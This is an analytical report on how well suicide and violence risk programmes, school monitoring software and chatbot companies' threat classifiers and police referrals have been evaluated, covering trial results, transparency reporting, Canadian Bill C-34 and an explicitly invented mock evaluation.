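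One programme, care management, used outreach to assess patients' risk and arrange follow-up. The other taught four skills online, including mindfulness and slow breathing, with reminders from a coach. Both lasted up to a year and reached patients mainly through secure messages. According to the trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the researchers assigned patients to groups before asking whether they wanted help, and didn't contact the usual-care group. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering help, including to people who ignored the offer.

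| Group | Patients analysed | Actively took part | Self-harmed within 18 months | Rate relative to usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care management | 6,230 | 31% | 172 | 1.07 |
| Skills training | 6,227 | 39% | 206 | 1.29 |
| Usual care | 6,187 | – | 162 | 1 |

Care management made no detectable difference. Patients offered skills training harmed themselves 29 percent more often than those in usual care, or about seven more people per 1,000. Of the 540 people in the table who harmed themselves, 45 died.

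The increase barely met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, so its true size could be much smaller. Better record-keeping might explain part of it, since patients in touch with a coach may be more likely to seek treatment after an injury and so appear in the records. But self-harm that led to a hospital stay or death, which is harder to miss, also appeared more common in the skills group, although that difference could be due to chance.

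According to the researchers, quoted in Psychiatric News (2022), the trial showed that these "low-intensity" versions of the two treatments were no better than usual care. They didn't conclude that health systems should stop looking for patients at risk. SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* adds that all the patients had access to specialist mental health services, and that the results might differ for people without that access. Those people would include many chatbot users.

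Of all these studies, this trial most resembles what a chatbot company does when it sends messages to people who have disclosed suicidal thoughts. A helpline number requires much less of someone than an online course, so it may well be harmless. But the net-benefit calculation for the helpline message was based on the assumption that a needless message is only a trivial annoyance. That assumption may be wrong, since an offer of help seems to have made things worse in this trial.

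The result also casts some doubt on Ross and colleagues' estimate that a suicide flag could pay for itself at a precision of 0.8 percent. They assumed that safety planning and telephone calls reduce attempts by 17 percent. Care management was a different programme, but the largest reduction compatible with its result was 16 percent.

### Getting doctors to ask

Walsh and colleagues tested whether an alert could get doctors to ask about suicide in the neurology clinics of Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which didn't screen every patient. When a patient checked in, a model estimated the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If it was 2 percent or more, the computer alerted the clinician, randomly using a pop-up window for half of these visits and a small icon in the patient's record for the other half. Alerts appeared at 596 of 7,732 visits, involving 561 patients.

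Clinicians decided to screen the patient at 42 percent of visits with a pop-up and 4 percent of visits with an icon. But they documented an assessment at only 22 percent of visits with a pop-up, compared with 8 percent of similar visits a year earlier.

No patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt or episode of suicidal thoughts in the next 30 days. This doesn't show that the alerts prevented harm. The model had given these patients an average risk of slightly more than 3 percent, which implies about 19 attempts, about ten of them in the icon group. Clinicians hardly ever asked patients in that group about suicide, so the alerts can't explain why it had no recorded attempts, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk of neurology patients, or the hospital's records missed their attempts.

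Walsh and colleagues designed the trial to detect a change in screening, for which 75 patients per group would have been enough. They call for a larger trial to test whether the system prevents suicide attempts.

### Chicago's list

In March 2013, the Chicago police gave district commanders a list of 426 people whom a model and police analysts considered likely to be involved in gun violence. The model actually estimated each person's risk of being killed, based on how often police had arrested them alongside people who later became homicide victims, or alongside those victims' associates.

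The police refused to assign people to the list at random, so Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) built a comparison group for *Predictions put into practice*. They started with 17,754 people who had similar links to homicide victims but weren't on the list, and weighted them to resemble the listed people in age, arrests and other characteristics. The weighting reduced the group's effective sample size to only about 273, and its average risk score was still somewhat lower than that of the listed people.

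Over the next year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. Citywide, monthly homicides fell by about four after the list began. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with a start date two months earlier, they found a fall of about six, so homicides were already declining before the list began.

The list did affect the police, as listed people were 39 percent more likely than the comparison group to have any recorded contact with officers. They were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this is based on nine arrests in the listed group and five in the comparison group. The researchers found little evidence that being listed made people more violent. The police suggested instead that listed people were arrested more often because officers checked the list for suspects after a shooting.

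If that is right, counting arrests would have made the list seem good at identifying future shooters, when it had really influenced whom the police investigated. A chatbot company's referrals could have the same effect if officers keep the names and return to them after later crimes.

Commanders received no specific instructions for using the list and had little idea what to do with it. More than two-thirds of the presentations that the researchers observed at police management meetings didn't mention it. Most districts told officers to visit the people on the list or to make contact if they noticed them. Only one of the 22 districts sent someone to warn people that they were in danger and to offer services. So the study provides little evidence about whether a well-designed response would have worked.

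The list also limited what any response could have achieved, because it included only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year. If the police had saved all three, homicides would have fallen by less than 1 percent.

### Software that reads what people write

The programmes for veterans and neurology patients relied on medical records, and Chicago's list relied on arrests. Software that monitors people's own words is more like a threat classifier, but the evidence about its effects is much weaker.

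Facebook began using software in 2017 to find posts and live videos by people who seemed suicidal, and its staff could ask local emergency services to check on them. A count of these checks can show how often the system was used, but not how many of the people would have died without a check.

RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) describes similar software, from companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian, that monitors millions of American students' school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm. In a survey cited by *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, nine in ten secondary school teachers said their school used technology to monitor students online.

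GoGuardian claims that counties using its Beacon software have youth suicide rates 26 percent lower, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. But counties that buy the software may differ from others in income, school counselling or access to guns, and their rates may have been lower before they bought it.

The company also credits the software with reducing student suicides in Neosho, Missouri, from an average of two a year to none. A district with a true average of two a year would have none in about one year out of seven by chance. If schools tend to buy the software after an unusually bad period, their true average is lower than it looks, and a fall to zero is even less surprising. A vendor with thousands of districts to choose from can always find some where suicides stopped.

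RAND's study of school monitoring relied on interviews, so it couldn't determine whether the software works. According to K-12 Dive, respondents, including parents and school staff, were concerned about the lack of research on the tools' accuracy, but the researchers still considered the tools potentially useful for preventing suicide. The digital-rights group EFF, which opposes the software, says that no comprehensive independent study has linked it to safer students and that schools short of mental health staff often pass alerts to the police. An essay in Time warns that alerts about LGBTQ students' searches may reveal their sexuality to school officials.

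Chatbot companies are now adding alerts. Meta announced in July 2026 that it would tell parents when a teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with its chatbot (Constantin, 2026, *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*). In May, OpenAI began letting adults name a trusted contact. *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (OpenAI, 2026) justifies the feature by citing expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide. That is a reasonable basis for trying the feature, but having close friends is very different from having one of them receive an alarming notification.

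No published study appears to have examined whether chatbot alerts to parents, trusted contacts or the police reduce self-harm or violence. Outside testers have checked only whether the alerts arrive. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers posing as teenagers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

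*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the tests produced two alerts from 450 prompts and that OpenAI disputes the findings. This ratio doesn't measure the system's sensitivity, because some prompts may not have warranted an alert. Waiting for a history of worrying conversations may also spare many parents a false alarm. But it would mean that a teenager who writes about suicide on a new account gets no help from this feature, even if parents respond well to the alerts they do receive.

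### How many people would a trial need?

A study with few events can miss a useful benefit or a serious harm. The ranges below show which effects remain plausible after each study. The Chicago ranges are approximate and come from the published estimates and their standard errors.

| Programme | Outcome | Most favourable plausible effect | Least favourable plausible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH VET, over two years | Suicide | 32% lower | 24% higher |
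| Care management by message | Self-harm | 16% lower | 37% higher |
| Skills training by message | Self-harm | 2% higher | 64% higher |
| Chicago's list | Being shot | 63% lower | 75% higher |

REACH VET may therefore have prevented anywhere from none to almost a third of suicides among the patients it flagged. Chicago's list could have more than halved shootings of the people on it without the researchers being able to detect it. The estimate from the trial of messages is somewhat more precise, even though the trial recorded 540 events and the two-year study of REACH VET recorded 904 suicides. This is because random assignment let the trial's researchers compare two groups directly, while the REACH VET estimate combines the chance variation in four groups.

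A common rule of thumb gives the number of people that a trial needs in each of two equal groups:

people per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average risk in the two groups and d is the difference between their risks. With the factor of 16, the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of size d, and a 5 percent chance of a false positive if there is no difference.

If one person in 1,000 would have the outcome without help and the programme cuts that risk by 20 percent, the two risks are 0.1 and 0.08 percent. Their average, p, is 0.0009, and their difference, d, is 0.0002. The trial needs about 360,000 people per group, or 720,000 in total. The expected number of events is 360 in the group without the programme and 288 in the group with it.

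The requirement changes quickly with the event rate and the size of the benefit:

| Risk without the programme | Reduction | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 20% | 12,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 36,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 360,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 3.6 million |

The last row shows the risk for flagged users of the invented service if the classifier's likelihood ratio were 10, as it is for some suicide models. A better classifier would allow a smaller trial, because events would be more common among the people it flagged. Dent and colleagues calculate that even among very high-risk veterans, detecting a 10 percent difference in suicides over a year would take about 1.4 million patients.

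Low participation further increases the number of people a trial needs. If a programme cuts risk by 20 percent among participants, but only 31 percent of the group takes part, as with care management, the average reduction across the whole group is about 6 percent. At a risk of one in 1,000, the trial would then need about 4 million people per group.

A large chatbot company might still find enough people for a trial. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million of its users a week indicate a suicide plan or intent, so it could compare two versions of a response with more people than any hospital could. This wouldn't show whether either version was better than doing nothing.

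Learning the outcomes would be harder. Suppose the company matches all 720,000 people against a register, with the same error rates as the Australian study of prisoners, which found 88.4 percent of true deaths and wrongly matched about 0.3 percent of living people. Each group would contain about 1,080 false events, several times the number of true ones. The trial's chance of detecting the 20 percent reduction would fall from 80 percent to about 23 percent. If stricter matching found only 70 percent of the true events but wrongly matched one person in 10,000, the chance would be about 60 percent.

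## What do companies publish, and what would a sound evaluation report?

No chatbot company appears to have published the precision or sensitivity of a threat classifier measured against real attacks or suicides. The figures that companies publish are mostly estimates of what users write and counts of the actions taken in response.

### What OpenAI's figures can support

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in how the company measures them can change the result significantly.

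The post doesn't include the error rates of the system that did the counting or an interval for the estimate. Suppose the system recognised 80 percent of the people who wrote such things. If it also wrongly counted one in 10,000 of the other users, the true share would be about 0.175 percent, or 1.4 million people. If it instead wrongly counted one in 1,000, the share would be about 0.06 percent, or 500,000 people.

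The estimate is still good evidence that a very large number of people write to ChatGPT about suicide. It is a poor baseline for measuring a trend, because OpenAI expects its tools to change and warns that later figures may not be comparable. In the same post, OpenAI scores a new model's replies as 91 percent compliant with its policies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9 percent isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

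On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter, or slightly more than two a day. Rijo lists what the announcement left out: which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, and how many users or conversations they came from. OpenAI also gave no figure for an earlier quarter. If the next total is 300, users may have become more dangerous, reviewers may have become less cautious about making referrals, or ChatGPT may have more users.

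OpenAI publishes more detail about other contacts with the authorities. Its transparency page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported receiving 75 government requests for the content of chats and disclosing data in response to 62. A similar table for referrals could show how many the company sent, how many the police answered, and what officers found.

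OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will contain anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI hasn't listed the measures it will include.

The report will come out too early to contain a year's outcomes for that period, but OpenAI could include what it knows about people flagged in 2025.

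OpenAI is also changing its safeguards partway through the period. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. An ended chat leaves the classifier less text to analyze, and a user whose account is paused may move to another chatbot. Monthly counts, unlike a single half-yearly total, would let readers separate the period before these changes from the period after.

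### Other companies

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also refers users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman accused of telling Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company told the local police, who arrested her. The sheriff said she had used Claude like a diary.

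She is charged with making a written threat, so even a conviction would not show whether she would have attacked anyone. The guilty plea in OpenAI's Florida case left the same question open. Readers also cannot tell from this case how many other users Anthropic has referred. No count of referrals from Google, Meta or Character.AI seems to be public either.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The referral count measures only what the operator did, so if an operator lowers its threshold and shows the helpline number twice as often, its total will double even if just as many users die by suicide.

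The European Union's Digital Services Act requires annual reports to include indicators of how accurate automated moderation tools are. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* doesn't include these indicators and leaves the data to separate templates. Even a full set of error rates would normally measure how often the tools disagree with moderators' decisions about illegal or prohibited content, and those decisions are only proxy labels for later violence. The counts are also easy to misread, because OpenAI can record several actions against one piece of content and classes warnings to users as suspensions.

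Canada has proposed rules since the Tumbler Ridge shooting but has not yet adopted them. The government introduced its online safety bill in June 2026, and the responsible minister cited the shooting when he defended the bill before a parliamentary committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill was still before the committee in early December. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) criticises the bill for leaving dozens of important questions to later regulations.

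The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), as introduced in June, would require a new commission to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the national police. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold sounds broader than OpenAI's policy of referring imminent and credible risks, so referrals might rise if companies followed the guidelines.

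Each large chatbot company would also have to submit a safety plan to the commission. The plan would include the company's criteria for notifying the police, the number and circumstances of its notifications, the agencies that received them, and the staff assigned to its safety duties. These details would fill several gaps in OpenAI's announcement.

But the bill doesn't require a company to check whether its notifications were right. Instead, the plan has to assess how well the company prevents its chatbot from producing harmful content or behaving harmfully. The bill also says companies needn't search proactively for harmful content, so a low number of notifications could mean that few of a company's users are dangerous or that the company does little searching.

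Another provision would require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. That may be a good rule, but it would make evaluation harder because there would be no comparable group of Canadian users who wrote such things and received no intervention.

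### An evaluation from start to finish

The evaluation below is invented, including every number. It covers 20 million adults in one country, each with one account.

In December 2026, before the first score, the company writes down two outcomes: suicide, and killing or trying to kill someone else. Each counts if it happens within 365 days of a person's first flag of the year. It also fixes the threshold and the calculations in advance, and gives a dated copy of the plan to an outside body so that readers can see any later changes.

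Throughout 2027, the company stores every score, including those of people it never flags, along with the date, the versions of the classifier and chatbot, and any action it takes. It flags 20,000 people, bans 1,850 of them and refers another 150 to the police. Reviewers read all the flagged accounts and an audit sample of 10,000 unflagged accounts, without knowing which ones were flagged.

An independent body matches the accounts to death registers and police records, which include attackers who died before trial. It can match only 70 percent of users, because the rest gave no reliable name or birth date. It follows flagged people from their first flag and everyone else from a random date in 2027.

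The last follow-up period finishes at the end of 2028. The independent body waits until June 2029 to search the records, to allow for late entries. That autumn the company publishes these results, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| Mock report (all numbers invented) | Reviewer judges the account serious | Suicide | Killing or attempted killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged people checked | 20,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
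| Of these, positive | 6,000 | 35 | 7 |
| Precision | 30% (29–31%) | 0.25% (0.17–0.35%) | 0.05% (0.02–0.10%) |
| Unflagged people checked | 10,000 | 13,986,000 | 13,986,000 |
| Of these, positive | 12 | 1,645 | 133 |
| Sensitivity | 20% (13–33%) | 2.1% (1.5–2.9%) | 5% (2–10%) |
| Precision without action, if bans and referrals prevent between none and three-quarters of the harm | – | 0.25–0.36% | 0.05–0.14% |
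| Precision if unmatched people have between half and three times the risk of matched people | – | 0.21–0.40% | 0.04–0.08% |
| Precision under both assumptions | – | 0.21–0.57% | 0.04–0.22% |

The company could have filled in the first column by early 2028 and advertised a precision of 30 percent. Measured against suicides, the precision is below 0.3 percent. The classifier also missed about 98 percent of the suicides, which is similar to the share missed by the model used for American veterans.

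The last three rows show how much the precision depends on things the company can't observe. Among the matched people it banned or referred, five died by suicide and four killed or tried to kill someone. If its actions prevented three-quarters of the harm, those numbers would have been 20 and 16 had it not acted. The calculation assumes that bans and referrals never provoke harm, and the ranges leave out chance, so the real uncertainty is wider than the ranges show.

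The company should report on referrals separately, because they are a different decision. Suppose the independent body could match 105 of the 150 people referred, and three of those 105 killed or tried to kill someone. That is 2.9 percent, with an interval from 0.6 to 8.1 percent. In the earlier net-benefit example, police visits were worthwhile above a risk of 20 percent if they prevented one attack in 50, and above 2 percent if they prevented one in four. At a risk of 2.9 percent, these referrals did more good than harm if visits prevent one attack in four, but more harm than good if they prevent one in 50. The evaluation can't show which is closer to the truth, because it doesn't measure how many attacks police visits prevent.

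The results arrive almost three years after the plan, by which time the company has probably replaced the classifier. In the meantime, the company can publish its flags, actions and reviewers' verdicts every six months, provided it labels the verdicts as opinions and later adds the outcomes to the same table.

### The medical standards

Medical researchers have agreed standards for reporting studies of prediction models. One is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Collins and colleagues published in 2024. Researchers who follow it define the outcome and its time horizon, state how many people had the outcome, and explain how they handled missing data and any treatment people received. They also give confidence intervals and say where to find the study's protocol.

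PROBAST+AI (Moons et al., 2025) is a checklist for judging whether a study's design could have distorted its results. It updates the version that reviewers used when they rated all 167 suicide and self-harm models at high risk of bias. Its questions cover the people studied, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis.

An evaluation that counted arrests caused by the company's own referrals would do badly on the questions about the outcome, because the police knew about the flag when they made the arrest. The mock evaluation avoids this problem for suicide if coroners don't know whom the company flagged, but only partly for attacks, because the police may investigate referred people more closely. Its 1,680 suicides and 140 attackers both exceed the 100 events that guidance for the older PROBAST recommended for testing a model. Its greatest weakness is that outcomes are missing for 30 percent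 of people, and a strict reader might rate the risk of bias as high for that reason alone.

The medical standards don't cover everything a chatbot company should report. They were written mainly for doctors treating the person at risk, whereas a referral may protect one person by sending the police to another. The company would also have to report what officers found and whether anyone was harmed during a visit. TRIPOD+AI encourages researchers to share their code, which a company will almost certainly refuse for a threat classifier. The company could instead let an outside tester run the classifier without taking a copy.

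### Objections to publishing

A record of danger scores for 20 million people could do a lot of harm if it leaked. The police might also demand the list of flagged people for an unrelated investigation. Canada's legal review of its bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. An opinion article, Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, warns about chatbot companies becoming intermediaries between users and the police. It argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue give the companies strong incentives to avoid breaking the rules. The digital-rights group OpenMedia asked the parliamentary committee to build protection for users' rights into the safety plans, according to Schuler's *OpenMedia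 to CHPC*.

The company already scores its users, and evaluation requires only a brief record of each score, not the chats. The company can destroy the key that connects scores to names once the independent body has finished. But evaluation still requires keeping records for years that the company might otherwise delete, including records of people who never did anything wrong. A law barring any other use of these records would protect people better than a company's promise.

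Companies may also argue that publication would help dangerous people avoid detection. That is a good reason to keep the threshold, the test conversations and the phrases that raise the score secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold counts. Publishing that the classifier flagged 5 percent of killers would reveal that it misses most of them, but not how to avoid being flagged. Under the Canadian bill, the commission would receive the circumstances of each police notification, but the company would have to leave them out of the version it publishes.

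Legal liability may be the companies' main objection. Suppose the independent body finds that a company flagged a man and dismissed the flag, and that he killed someone four months later. The victim's family would want that record. NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026) mentions a California lawsuit alleging that OpenAI should have alerted the police to warning signs in a user's conversations. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it not to look for more such cases.

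Avoiding an evaluation protects a company less than it seems, because families can find chats on a dead relative's phone and courts can order the company to produce them. The Canadian bill would also require companies to keep the records needed to check whether they had complied with it. Legislators could also prevent claimants from using an evaluation's findings in court, as many American states do for hospitals' internal reviews of medical mistakes. To be fair to families, such a rule should cover only the evaluation and leave the original chats and flags available as evidence.

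Small counts can identify people. If the mock report divided its seven flagged attackers by age, region and action taken, one row might contain only a banned 19-year-old in a thinly populated province. Anyone who followed the local news could name him and learn that the company had flagged him. Hiding that row wouldn't be enough if readers could subtract the other rows from the total.

The Canadian bill has this problem too. It bars personal information from the safety plans, but the public version could still name each police force that a company notified, unless doing so might prejudice an investigation. If a force serves a small town and received only one notification, neighbours may be able to guess whom the officers visited.

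The usual remedy is to combine small groups, for example by publishing regional results only after several years' cases have accumulated. The independent body could also pool results from several companies, but this would make it harder to tell which company's classifier was failing. The national totals should still be public, even if the number of flagged attackers is one or zero, because withholding every small number would leave out most of the findings about attacks.
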